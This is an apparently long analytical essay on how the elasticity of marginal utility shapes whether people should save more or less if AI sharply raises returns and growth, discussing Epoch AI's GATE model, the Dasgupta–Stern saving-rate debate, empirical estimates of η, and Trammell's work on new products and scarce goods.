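The planner spends this much even though its required return is very high. GATE's default settings lead to growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. If consumption per person grew that fast, the planner's ρ of 5 percent and η of 1.45 would give a required return of about 38 percent a year. In the model, a great deal of AI investment earns at least that much.

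Epoch AI's paper lists the default η as 1.45 but gives it as 1.5 when explaining the choice. The difference hardly matters, since it changes the required return by about one percentage point at 23 percent growth. The limit on η matters more, because users can set it only between 1 and 6 and so cannot see what the planner would do if η were below 1.

The paper names η as one of the settings that change how aggressively the planner invests in AI research. However, Epoch AI's documentation lists three other settings as the most important: the amount of computing power that full automation requires, how early partial automation begins, and how much research improves chips and software. Epoch AI promises a fuller analysis of which settings matter most.

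The Ramsey rule gives a rough idea of how η could affect growth. At a return of 38 percent, a planner with η of 1.45 wants consumption to grow by about 23 percent a year, while a planner with η of 6 wants growth of only 5.5 percent. The planner with the higher η places less value on extra consumption for the rich, so at the same returns it would consume more at the start and invest less. In GATE, this preference can therefore delay the fast growth or prevent it.

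The planner's $25 trillion is about 65 times what the five largest US technology firms spent on capital in 2025. Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with more conservative assumptions. They first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which hardly changed the model's 2025 investment. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both changes, AI investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

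They consider other explanations, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes and uncertainty about the cost of robots. They also accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out. On balance, they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to think that GATE exaggerates the returns, since they also do not believe its forecast of growth in 2027.

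No such planner exists, but Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that sufficiently complete markets would lead to the same choices, except that companies ignore the benefits their research brings to others. Attracted by high returns, households would then supply the money that the planner takes directly from output. However, GATE does not calculate interest rates, so it cannot show how much of AI's return an ordinary saver would receive.

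## What changes when the elasticity is above or below one?

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives one reason to expect ordinary savers to receive some of AI's return. In its model, AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer workers and less ordinary capital, but it also makes each extra worker or machine add more to output, so wages and the return on ordinary capital both rise.

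A higher return has two opposing effects on saving. Each unit saved now buys more later, which is a reason to save more (the substitution effect). But the higher return also makes savers richer over their lifetimes, so they can afford to consume more both now and later, which is a reason to save less (the income effect). For people who live entirely on what they already own, the substitution effect is stronger if η is below one, the income effect is stronger if η is above one, and the two cancel if η is exactly one.

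### Why one is the dividing line

*Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Flynn, Schmidt and Toda, 2022) illustrates this with a household that receives all its income now. If the household has 100, is not impatient and can earn no interest, it consumes 50 now and saves 50.

If the household's savings earn 50 percent and it still saves 50, it will consume 75 later. An extra unit of saving buys 1.5 units of later consumption, but each of those units adds less wellbeing because the household will be richer.

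| η | Worth of a later unit, relative to before | Worth of saving one more unit, relative to before | Best consumption now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 55 |

With η = 1, a saved unit buys 50% more, but each unit it buys is worth only two thirds as much, so the household has no reason to change its saving. With η = 2, later units are worth so much less that saving becomes less attractive despite its higher return.

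In the standard model, η also measures how much people dislike risk. Flynn and colleagues use a more general model that separates the two, and find that the dividing line depends on people's willingness to move consumption between dates, so a very risk-averse investor could be on either side of it.

### A saver who lives on capital

Take someone with wealth W, no wages and a constant return r, who plans for an endless future (perhaps on behalf of descendants). By the Ramsey rule, consumption should grow at g = (r − ρ)/η. At a return of r, a stream of consumption that starts at c and grows at g has a present value of c/(r − g). The saver can afford it if that equals W, so consumption out of wealth, m, is r − g:

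m = r − (r − ρ)/η = (ρ + (η − 1)r)/η

In m, the return is always multiplied by η − 1, so a higher return raises consumption out of wealth if η is above one and lowers it if η is below one. If η = 1, the saver consumes a fraction ρ of wealth each year, whatever the return.

If ρ is 5 percent, a rise in the return from 6 to 20 percent increases m from 5.5 to 12.5 percent when η = 2, but reduces it from 4.75 to 1.25 percent when η = 0.8.

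### When people expect the return to rise later

The argument about AI concerns people who expect a higher return but do not have it yet. Imagine they learn that the return will stay at 6 percent for ten years and then be 20 percent for good. Let m be consumption out of wealth at the old return and m′ at the new one, and let T be the ten years of waiting. The present value of consumption shrinks at rate m each year before the change and at rate m′ afterwards. Adding up both stretches and setting the total equal to W gives

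c = W / [(1 − e^(−mT))/m + e^(−mT)/m′]

The part of the bracket with m covers the ten years of waiting, and the part with m′ covers everything after them. The saver's income is 6 percent of wealth until the return rises, so consumption also gives a saving rate:

| η | Consumption before the news | Consumption after the news | Saving rate before | Saving rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.75% of wealth | 1.7% | 21% | 71% |
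| 1 | 5% | 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 8.1% | 8% | −35% |

Two equally impatient savers each have $1 million and hear the same news that the return will rise. The saver with η = 2 raises consumption from $55,000 a year to about $81,000. That is more than the $60,000 the money earns, so this saver's wealth shrinks to about $683,000 by the time the return rises. The saver with η = 0.8 cuts consumption to about $17,000 a year and has $1.57 million by then.

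The example holds W fixed when the news arrives, although the news could also move share prices.

### Why the saving rate can mislead

Once the return has risen, income is r times wealth and consumption is m times wealth. The share of income saved is therefore (r − m)/r, or

s = (r − ρ)/(ηr)

If ρ is positive, this saving rate rises with r for every η, even when consumption out of wealth rises too. (If ρ is zero, it is 1/η at every return.)

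The saver with η = 2 saves 8 percent of income before the news and 37.5 percent once the return reaches 20 percent. The saving rate rises because income per dollar of wealth more than triples, even though consumption also more than doubles, from 5.5 to 12.5 percent of wealth. During the ten years between the news and the higher return, the saver consumes more than their income, so a high saving rate after AI has raised returns does not mean that people should save more while they wait.

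Total saving can also rise without anyone changing the share of income they save. Summers (1982), in *Tax Policy, the Rate of Return, and Savings*, imagines two groups with equal wages, one of which always saves 15 percent of its income and the other 5 percent. Over time, the thriftier group comes to own 78 percent of the capital. On average, the two groups then save 10 cents of each dollar of wages and 13 cents of each dollar of capital income. Summers was studying taxes, but by the same arithmetic, if AI moved a dollar of income from wages to capital, total saving would rise by three cents.

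### Dasgupta's 97.5 percent

The best-known use of the saving formula is Dasgupta's objection to the Stern Review, mentioned earlier. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, applied the Review's ρ of 0.1 percent and η of 1 to a simple economy with a 4 percent return:

s = (4 − 0.1)/(1 × 4) = 97.5 percent

Britain was saving about 15 percent of its output at the time. Dasgupta called the result "patently absurd" because the present generation would impoverish itself for richer ones. People would start by consuming 0.1 percent of their wealth a year, although they could consume 4 percent without reducing it. Their consumption would grow by 3.9 percent a year, but would take about 95 years to reach the level they could have had from the start by saving nothing.

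In *Discounting Climate Change*, Dasgupta (2008) accepts the low ρ and attributes the problem to η. He gives the saving rates for higher values of η: 49 percent if η = 2, 32 percent if η = 3 and 24 percent if η = 4. He suggests an η between 2 and 3, perhaps higher. He also thinks it should "set off alarm bells" that with η = 1 the share of wealth people save does not depend on the return. This is odd for a moral rule, because it asks people to give up the same share of their wealth whether their sacrifice helps later generations a little or enormously.

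The economist Brad DeLong replied that Dasgupta had left out technical progress. If technology raises output by 3 percent a year without any saving, people need to save only enough for the other 0.9 points of growth. At a 4 percent return, that takes 22.5 percent of output, which leaves 77.5 percent to consume. Econlib quotes DeLong's reply but doubts that he could easily defend a figure as high as 3 percent.

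Dasgupta answered that his definition of capital already includes skills, knowledge and nature, so all growth, including growth in workers' productivity, must come from investment. He and DeLong disagree about whether growth needs saving, and η = 1 looks much worse as a moral choice if it does.

Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, attributes the 97.5 percent saving rate to another assumption, that output in Dasgupta's economy is proportional to capital. The return therefore stays at 4 percent however much people save. In most growth models, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. The best long-run saving rate then cannot exceed capital's share of income, usually about 30 percent.

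Smith tested this in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The best saving rate never exceeded 32 percent with the Review's original values, or 26 percent with η = 2, which Stern said he would have chosen in hindsight. In 2155, the rates were 26 and 24 percent respectively, compared with 21 percent under Nordhaus's own values.

This reply works well for an economy that needs workers but is weaker for one that AI has automated. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, adding machines no longer creates a shortage of people to use them. In the basic model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that makes machines better at each task, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent in the long run. Smith's ceiling then rises to 100 percent as well.

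Stern, too, objected that Dasgupta's economy was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but asked how anyone could test a moral assumption except in a stark case where its effects are visible. According to Smith, Kenneth Arrow wanted a stricter test, in which the best saving rate should be morally acceptable under any physically possible technology. Full automation is a reason to take that test seriously. With a 20 percent return and ρ of 0.1 percent, people would have to save 99.5 percent of their income if η is 1, and about half if η is 2.

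### When no plan is best

The formula for m makes sense only if it gives a positive number, which requires

ρ > (1 − η)r

If this condition fails, delaying consumption is always better. Suppose a saver has η = 0.8, ρ of 5 percent and a return of 30 percent. For any consumption plan, the saver could instead consume nothing for a year and then follow the same plan with more wealth. Consumption at each stage of the plan would be about 35 percent higher, which raises wellbeing by about 6 percent, while discounting for the year's delay lowers it by about 5 percent. The delayed plan is therefore about 1 percent better, and delaying a second year improves it again. But waiting forever means never consuming anything, which is the worst plan of all, so there is no best plan.

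With η = 0.8 and ρ of 5 percent, the problem begins at a return of 25 percent. With ρ of 1 percent, it begins at 5 percent, which many investors hope to earn without AI. If AI kept raising the return without limit, any η below one would eventually cause the problem. A version of it arises in *Data-Driven Automation*, where savers in an AI economy can achieve infinite wellbeing even after discounting. GATE avoids it by not letting users set η below one. With GATE's ρ of 5 percent and the 38 percent return discussed earlier, a planner with an endless future would have no best plan if η were below about 0.87.

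People have finite lives, and a saver who knows which year will be their last always has a best plan. But if the condition fails, that plan sets aside more of today's wealth for each year than for the year before, which postpones most of life's enjoyment to old age.

Without pure time preference, a best plan may not exist even if saving earns nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, attributed to the mathematician David Gale, in which infinitely many generations share a cake that neither grows nor spoils. If one generation gets a bigger slice than another, moving some cake from the bigger slice to the smaller one raises total wellbeing. Only equal slices could therefore be best, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing.

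If η is above one and the return is positive, the condition holds even when ρ is zero, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can provide. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, which approaches zero as consumption grows but never reaches it. A household that consumes $50,000 a year would gain only as much from unlimited riches as it would lose by falling to $25,000. It would therefore refuse to halve its consumption this year for any amount of money next year, and it would not keep waiting for ever greater wealth. Ramsey's method of measuring how far people fall short of "bliss" needs a limit of this kind.

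If η is below one, utility has no upper limit, but it does have a lower one. Consuming nothing gives zero utility, so even starvation is only a finite loss, and a high enough return can make up for it, which is a strange implication. As Dasgupta notes, Arrow observed in 1965 that the simplest utility function with limits at both ends has an η below one for the poor and above one for the rich. Once people with such preferences became rich enough, a higher return would make them save less.

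### The value of future wages

Most people live on wages rather than capital, and for them a higher return has a third effect. It lowers their human wealth, which is the present value of their future wages. At 6 percent, a dollar of wages due in twenty years is worth 30 cents today, because 30 cents would grow into a dollar by then. At 20 percent, it is worth less than two cents. This loss gives workers a reason to consume less now, whatever η is.

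Summers stressed this effect in a 1981 paper and extended the analysis in a 1982 paper. When η is above one, which he considers more plausible, a higher return raises the share of total wealth that people consume but lowers that wealth, so consumption could rise or fall. The loss of wealth is greatest for young workers, whose wages lie furthest in the future, and it is greater when the return rises permanently than when it rises for five years. People's responses to ordinary swings in interest rates are therefore a poor guide to how they should respond if AI raises returns permanently.

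A worker who will earn $50,000 a year for the next forty years has human wealth of about $758,000 at a 6 percent return. If the return is going to rise to 20 percent in ten years, human wealth falls to about $513,000. Someone who retires within ten years loses no human wealth. The table shows what the worker should consume if ρ is 5 percent and the worker plans for descendants and owns no capital yet.

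| η | Before the news | Return rises, wages do not | Return rises, wages rise tenfold in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $36,000 | $8,900 | $30,200 |
| 1 | $37,900 | $25,600 | $87,200 |
| 2 | $41,700 | $41,700 | $141,800 |

If wages do not rise, the worker with η = 1 should save much more, although a saver with the same η who lives on capital would change nothing. Even with η = 2, the lower value of future wages cancels the reason to consume more. For the worker with η = 0.8, even a tenfold pay rise does not justify consuming more now. The two highest consumption figures exceed the worker's current wage, so they are possible only if the worker can borrow.

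Flynn and colleagues derive a general two-period version of this result. If a household saves some of its present income and also expects income later, a higher return raises its consumption now only if η exceeds a threshold above one. The threshold is the present value of all its later consumption divided by the part it pays for from savings. For example, a household that earns 100 now and 50 later, with no impatience and no interest, saves 25 now and consumes 75 in each period. Its threshold is 75/25 = 3, so with η = 2 a slightly higher return would make it save more.

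A higher return leaves households that plan to borrow against later income worse off, because they pay that higher rate on their loans.

So AI's effect on wages matters a great deal. In the example, wages would have to be about 2.8 times as high from year ten onwards just to keep human wealth at $758,000. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* predicts that wages will rise along with the return. *Data-Driven Automation* finds that wages eventually stagnate unless people can easily substitute the output of some tasks for that of others. If they can, and if some tasks benefit much more from data than others, automation remains incomplete and wages keep rising.

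### What the source of growth means for saving now

A society that must finance its own growth may have little saved at the start. A higher return makes people richer only on what they save, so if they save nothing yet, only the substitution effect operates at first. In the earlier example of a closed economy that produces 100 in each period and can turn one unit of investment into ten, people should invest about 60 if η = 0.8, 45 if η = 1 and about 16 if η = 2, and they should invest something in every case.

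The table brings these cases together. The figures for wages and for new projects come from the examples above.

| Why people expect to be richer | η = 0.8 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later income rises without extra saving, and the return stays the same | Save less | Save less | Save less |
| The return will rise, and the saver lives on capital | Save more | No change | Save less |
| The return will rise, and the saver lives on wages | Save less only if wages rise more than about twelvefold | Save less only if wages rise more than about 2.8-fold | Save less if wages rise at all |
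| A society that saves nothing finds projects that repay ten for one | Save 60 of every 100 | Save 45 of every 100 | Save 16 of every 100 |

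## What is the elasticity of marginal utility?

The standard model uses η for three purposes. It sets how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another, how much they dislike risk, and how much a gain to a poorer person counts against a loss to a richer one. The table gives an example of each:

- how much faster a saver's consumption should grow if the return rises by one percentage point
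- the certain amount of consumption that is as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000
- how much of a dollar taken from someone twice as rich as the recipient could go to waste before the transfer did more harm than good

| η | Extra growth of consumption | Certain amount | Acceptable waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | $72,900 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 point | $70,700 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 points | $68,600 | 65% |
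| 2 | 0.5 points | $66,700 | 75% |

The same person's choices about risk, inequality and time can imply different elasticities. Atkinson and colleagues (2009) asked people about hypothetical choices of all three kinds and concluded that the three concepts are "siblings, not triplets". *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) reports that the survey's median answers were between 3 and 5 for risk, between 2 and 3 for inequality, and 8.8 for differences over time.

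### Separating time from risk

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a utility function that gives time and risk a number each. The saver first replaces an uncertain future with the certain amount of consumption that would be just as good, M. This step depends on risk aversion, γ. The saver then weighs M against consumption now, which depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. With two periods,

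M = [E(c₂^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ))

U = [(1 − β) × c₁^(1−1/ψ) + β × M^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and β is the weight on the future, which is lower for an impatient saver. If γ equals 1/ψ, both equal η and this is the standard model again.

The difference matters for anyone who is unsure about AI. The household described earlier gives even odds to a tenfold rise in its consumption over twenty years and to ordinary growth of 2 percent. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, it required a safe return of 7.4 percent. If 1/ψ stays at 1.5 but γ is 5, the required return falls to 4.5 percent, because a cautious household plans mostly for the future with ordinary growth. If γ is 1, the required return rises to 9.6 percent.

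So the arguments in the earlier sections need different numbers. The response to a higher return depends on 1/ψ, and so does the Ramsey rule for a household that is sure of its future. The allowance for uncertainty depends heavily on γ. The utilitarian case for leaving less to richer descendants and Dasgupta's complaint about Stern's saving rates are both about inequality between different people, which neither γ nor ψ measures. A planner for a whole society, like the one in GATE, treats later generations as if they were the same person at later dates, so a single number has to cover both time and inequality.

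### Evidence from saving

Economists usually estimate ψ by comparing consumption growth with the expected real return. If growth rises by half a percentage point whenever the expected return rises by one percentage point, ψ is 0.5 and η is 2.

*Cross-country heterogeneity in intertemporal substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) collects 2,735 estimates of ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, from 169 published studies. The mean is 0.5. For the United States, which accounts for about half of the estimates, the mean is 0.6, so η, which equals 1/ψ, is about 1.7. Among the six countries with more than 50 estimates, the means range from 0.1 in Sweden to 0.9 in Japan. Only about 5 percent of the estimates come from models that separate ψ from risk aversion.

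Even these figures may overstate people's willingness to shift consumption. In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015), Havranek argues that researchers throw away too many low estimates. A negative ψ makes no sense in the theory, so a researcher who finds one tends to treat it as a fluke and try another method. An estimate that is too high by chance doesn't raise the same suspicion. If researchers reported everything, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones, but the less precise a reported estimate is, the larger it tends to be.

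After correcting for this, Havranek finds a mean ψ of zero in studies of whole economies and about 0.2 in studies of households. For households that own assets, he finds 0.3 to 0.4, which he considers the best guide. That range implies an η between 2.5 and 3.3. He finds no support in this literature for a ψ above 0.8, which is equivalent to an η below 1.25.

A ψ of zero would mean an infinite η, which is hard to believe as a description of people's preferences. A more likely explanation is that many households cannot respond to interest rates because they have no savings and cannot borrow. Flynn and colleagues warn that in such cases the measured response differs from the underlying preference. They suggest a test that requires knowing only whether people consume more or less after news that changes the value of saving, such as news that returns have become riskier. Where future wages don't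 complicate the result, people who consume less after bad news about saving have a ψ below one.

Groom and Maddison used quarterly British data for 1975 to 2011 to estimate η at 1.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.99.

### The case for an η below one

Many economists who study share prices use a ψ above one. The best-known example is a 2004 model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which the economy's growth rate drifts slowly up and down. They set ψ at 1.5, which makes 1/ψ about 0.67, and use Epstein-Zin preferences so that investors can still be very averse to risk.

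Better growth prospects raise expected dividends, but they also raise the return that investors require. Share prices rise relative to consumption only if the dividend effect is stronger, which requires ψ to be above one. In that case, shares lose value when long-run prospects worsen, so investors demand a large premium for holding them. According to Flynn and colleagues, a ψ below one often reverses these results.

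This evidence is indirect, because its reliability depends on the rest of the model. Bansal and Yaron also cited household studies, including one by Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) that they took to support a value well over one. Havranek notes that Rudebusch and Swanson (2012) cited the same study to support a value of 0.5.

A better argument is that the people who own most shares have a higher ψ than average. Studies of rich households or asset owners find a ψ about 0.21 higher on average, according to Havranek and colleagues. Across countries, ψ is 0.24 higher when the share of people who own stocks is ten percentage points higher. One likely reason is that poor households spend a larger share of their money on necessities, which they cannot easily put off. But adding 0.21 to the American mean gives only about 0.8, even before correcting for missing low estimates.

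### Evidence from risk

In *People Are Less Risk-Averse Than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separated it from ψ. After they corrected for selective reporting, the mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

Groom and Maddison inferred an η of 2.19 from British figures for wealth and for premiums and claims on non-life insurance. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who insure heavily despite a large mark-up are probably very averse to risk. But people also buy insurance because they misjudge risks or because of how the contracts are written, so the figure may not measure risk aversion alone.

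### Evidence from taxes, happiness and experts

To measure a society's dislike of inequality, economists can look at its income tax. Suppose governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. If η is constant, then

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If someone pays 20 percent of their income in tax, and 30 percent on the last pound, those rates imply an η of 1.6. A flat tax implies an η of exactly 1.

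Groom and Maddison applied this method to British earnings bands between 2000 and 2010, including national insurance contributions. They estimated η at 1.515 when they weighted each band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 when they weighted the bands equally. The method assumes equal sacrifice and cannot test that assumption, and real taxes also reflect lobbying, revenue needs and the fear of discouraging work. Governments' choices about foreign aid can imply an η below one.

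Happiness surveys come closer to measuring how much wellbeing extra money brings, which is what matters to a utilitarian. *The marginal utility of income* (2008), by Richard Layard and colleagues, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates of η ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. These estimates assume that people use the answer scale in the same way and that a step from 7 to 8 represents about the same gain in wellbeing as a step from 4 to 5. Allowing for some distortion of the scale lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

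Groom and Maddison combined their estimates with Layard's figure for Britain, 1.32, and got 1.53, with an interval of 1.44 to 1.61. They narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number (p = 0.076). This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the recent tax estimate, which is much more precise than the others, receives about 85 percent of the weight. Without it, the combined figure is 1.60 and the interval widens to 1.38 to 1.82, which still excludes one.

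Experts tend to choose lower values. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked over 200 academics who had published on discounting for a single value of η that governments could use for horizons beyond a century. The mean answer was 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1.

### What governments use

Britain's Treasury has long set η at 1 in the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending. It combined this with 2 percent growth, 0.5 percent for pure time preference and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, which gave a discount rate of 3.5 percent. But it used an η of 1.3 for inequality between people alive at the same time.

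In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 for both. They thought the British evidence pointed to about 1.5, but gave less weight to private saving and insurance than to social choices, happiness surveys and expert opinion. They also cut expected growth to 1.5 percent, so the wealth term, ηg, fell only from 2 to 1.875 percent. At 10 percent growth, the same change in η would add 2.5 percentage points to the required return.

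The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3 percent (University of York, 2026), as Freeman and Groom recommended. This rate includes one percentage point for the riskiness of ordinary projects.

According to Drupp and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 guidelines tie the discount rate to the yield on relatively safe assets such as government bonds, so officials don't have to choose an η.

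### Does η stay the same when people are ten times richer?

Nearly all the evidence on saving comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year. Assuming a constant η is convenient, but the assumption could fail in two obvious ways.

People may need a minimum amount of consumption, s, before they can enjoy anything else. If marginal utility is (c − s)^(−a), then η is a × c/(c − s), which is high for people near the minimum and falls towards a as they get richer. Alternatively, people may run out of things they want. If each extra dollar cuts marginal utility by the same percentage, η rises in proportion to consumption.

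The table compares these possibilities for people whose η is 1.5 today. In the second row, the minimum is 40 percent of their current consumption and a is 0.9. Each return is the one at which saving for twenty years would break even if ρ is zero.

| Assumption | η when ten times richer | Return if growth is 2% | Return if consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η | 1.5 | 3.0% | 18.9% |
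| Subsistence needs | 0.94 | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Satiation | 15 | 3.7% | 96% |

The three assumptions give similar answers for ordinary growth, so decades of data on saving might not distinguish them. Their answers differ enormously for a tenfold rise. All three still imply that a 5 percent return is too low, but they imply values of η both above and below one, so they differ on whether rich people would save more if the return were even higher.

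There is some evidence for each direction. Subsistence needs would explain why rich households have a higher ψ. Arrow's observation supports the opposite direction, because if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, its simplest form has an η above one for the rich. GATE uses the same η at every income, and Epoch AI lists the model's simple treatment of demand as a limitation.

Comparisons between people cover tenfold differences in income. *The marginal utility of income* found similar values of η across subgroups of the population, and the British tax data include earnings of up to £1.94 million. But taxes are of little use for estimating η among the very rich. Once most of someone's income falls in the top band, their average tax rate is close to their marginal rate, and the formula gives an η near one whatever society thinks about inequality.

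It is also unclear whether people in a society that becomes ten times richer would resemble today's rich people. A respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey noted that comparing people with different incomes gives different results from following a general rise in incomes. If the rich are satisfied partly because they have more than their neighbours, making everyone richer would add less wellbeing than comparing rich and poor people suggests. New goods could have the opposite effect by giving people more to want.

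### How strongly does the evidence put η above one?

Evidence from how people shift consumption over time is fairly strong that η is above one at today's incomes. Correcting for selective reporting pushes η higher, and the main contrary evidence comes from models of share prices. The wealthy do much of the saving but seem more willing than others to shift consumption, so this evidence is a weaker guide to how they would respond to AI.

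When η measures aversion to risk, it is probably above one for financial decisions. In other research the corrected mean is 1, which gives no reason to think η is above one rather than below it.

Estimates of η for inequality, based on taxes and happiness surveys, mostly fall between 1.2 and 1.6. The median expert chooses a value of one, and no survey could prove that wrong, because how much priority to give the worse off is partly a moral question. The utilitarian argument also depends less on the exact value of η than the argument about returns does. At a 5 percent return, the utilitarian argument holds in the tenfold case unless η is below about 0.42, and almost none of the estimates for inequality are that low.

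## Could extra wealth be worth as much in a richer future?

Estimates of η are based on how people choose among the goods available in their own time. The argument for saving less applies those estimates to future people, who may be able to buy things that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia. If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, extra money may keep its value even when people are much richer.

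In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less wellbeing than the last, and that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Yet no number of horses would make these people as well off as a middle-class American today. The ceiling must therefore depend on which goods exist, so a utility function based only on the amount of consumption cannot describe both societies.

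### A tenfold rise that leaves marginal utility unchanged

In Trammell's simplest model, a person spends C on N products that cost the same and cannot easily replace one another. The best plan is to spend C/N on each. If η now measures how quickly people tire of any one product, the marginal utility of consumption is (C/N)^(−η), which depends on consumption per product. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + η(g_C − g_N)

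where g_C is the growth of consumption and g_N the growth of the product range.

Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year on 100 kinds of product, or $500 on each. In twenty years it will spend $500,000 a year. The table shows what an extra dollar will be worth then if η is 1.5. It also shows the return at which saving breaks even if ρ is 1 percent.

| Products in twenty years | Spending on each | Worth of an extra dollar, relative to now | Break-even return |
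|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.03 | 20.0% |
| 200 | $2,500 | 0.09 | 14.0% |
| 500 | $1,000 | 0.35 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | $500 | 1 | 1.0% |

With 1,000 products, consumption has risen tenfold and marginal utility has not fallen. At a return of 5 percent, saving breaks even when the range of products grows about sixfold, or 9 percent a year.

This changes the utilitarian case, because the extra dollar does as much good later as it would now. Trammell points out that, with enough new products, a high η can favour redistribution today without weakening the case for sacrifices that benefit richer people later.

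### Better goods, cheap goods and longer lives

Marginal Revolution's January 2025 post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* presents a similar argument by Nicholas Decker. Televisions have become cheaper and much better. Decker argues that if AI greatly improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more wellbeing later, so people will want to save more. Rising saving and falling interest rates could then be signs that powerful AI is coming.

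Better quality alone is not enough to reach that conclusion. Suppose every item becomes as good as ten of today's and a household keeps buying the same number of items. A future dollar buys ten times as much, but the household already has the equivalent of ten times as much. As in the earlier example of the forest, the dollar is then worth more than it is now only if η is below one. Decker's claim needs the same condition for any improvement that works like a larger quantity, such as Trammell's example of a loaf of bread that is twice as big. Products that do something new are different, because they give people another use for their money.

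But even a wonderful new product may not do much for the value of extra money. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy man who died of an infection in 1836. Antibiotics might have saved his life, but they would have cost him so little of his fortune that their invention would hardly have changed what his next pound was worth to him. Extra money keeps its value only if new products give people worthwhile ways to spend a lot of it.

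Extra wealth might be worth as much in a richer future if it could buy longer life. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* uses a log utility scale on which life is just worth living at $1,000 a year. On that scale, a year at $50,000 scores 3.9 points and a year at $500,000 scores 6.2. A household on $50,000 should be willing to pay about $196,000 for one more year of life, and a household on $500,000 about $3.1 million, if their incomes would continue through that year.

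Now suppose that future medicine makes extra healthy years available for $310,000 each. Nobody on $50,000 would want one at that price. The household on $500,000 should buy as many as it can, because each dollar spent on them does as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption does for the poorer household. Once no more years are for sale, the richer household's next dollar goes to ordinary consumption, where it does only a tenth as much good.

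### Has extra money kept its value so far?

We can use interest rates to check how fast marginal utility falls. If people are content with the amount they save, it falls each year by the interest rate minus ρ. Trammell and Jones apply this to the United States between 1940 and 2024, with ρ at 1 percent. Their interest rate is the return on Treasury bills (short-term government debt) plus one percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on assets as convenient as cash.

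That rate averaged 0.9 percent after inflation, which implies that marginal utility hardly changed while consumption grew by about 2 percent a year. With η at 1.5 and no new products, marginal utility would have fallen to about a twelfth of its 1940 level. For it to have stayed nearly constant in Trammell's model, the product range must have grown about as fast as consumption.

This result is uncertain, partly because it includes the 1940s, when inflation far outpaced interest rates and savers probably did not expect to lose so much. If the calculation starts in 1950 instead, marginal utility falls by about a third, which is still much less than the standard formula predicts. Trammell also accepts that people may have saved as a precaution against disasters that never came. In that case, low interest rates would reflect fear of those disasters, and marginal utility would have fallen faster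 than savers expected.

The result depends most on the choice of interest rate. With a rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, marginal utility falls by 2.9 percent a year, almost exactly what an η of 1.5 implies if there are no new products.

But if the rate were that high, lifetime wellbeing as Trammell and Jones measure it would have fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe. They multiply marginal utility by the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and find that lifetime wellbeing may have risen more than fivefold over that period. So new products have probably helped keep up the value of extra money, but the data do not show by how much.

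Even if the range has grown by 2 percent a year, it would have to grow more than four times as fast for saving at 5 percent to break even in the tenfold case. That could happen if AI speeds up invention as much as production, but the original argument still holds if AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper.

A forecast of GDP growth does not show which of these will happen. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food and grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent. The quartets make people better off, but GDP is eventually lower than it would have been without them.

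### Things that stay scarce

AI cannot make more of everything. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and the human touch among the goods that could remain in fixed supply. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that such a good will permanently hold back GDP growth before GDP has risen more than tenfold.

Saving more to afford scarce goods such as beach houses may not work. If everyone becomes ten times richer over twenty years and the number of beach houses stays the same, their price will probably rise about tenfold too. Money saved at 5 percent over that time would then buy only about a quarter as much of a beach house as it buys today. Someone who wants one would do better to buy it now, unless today's price already reflects the expected rise.

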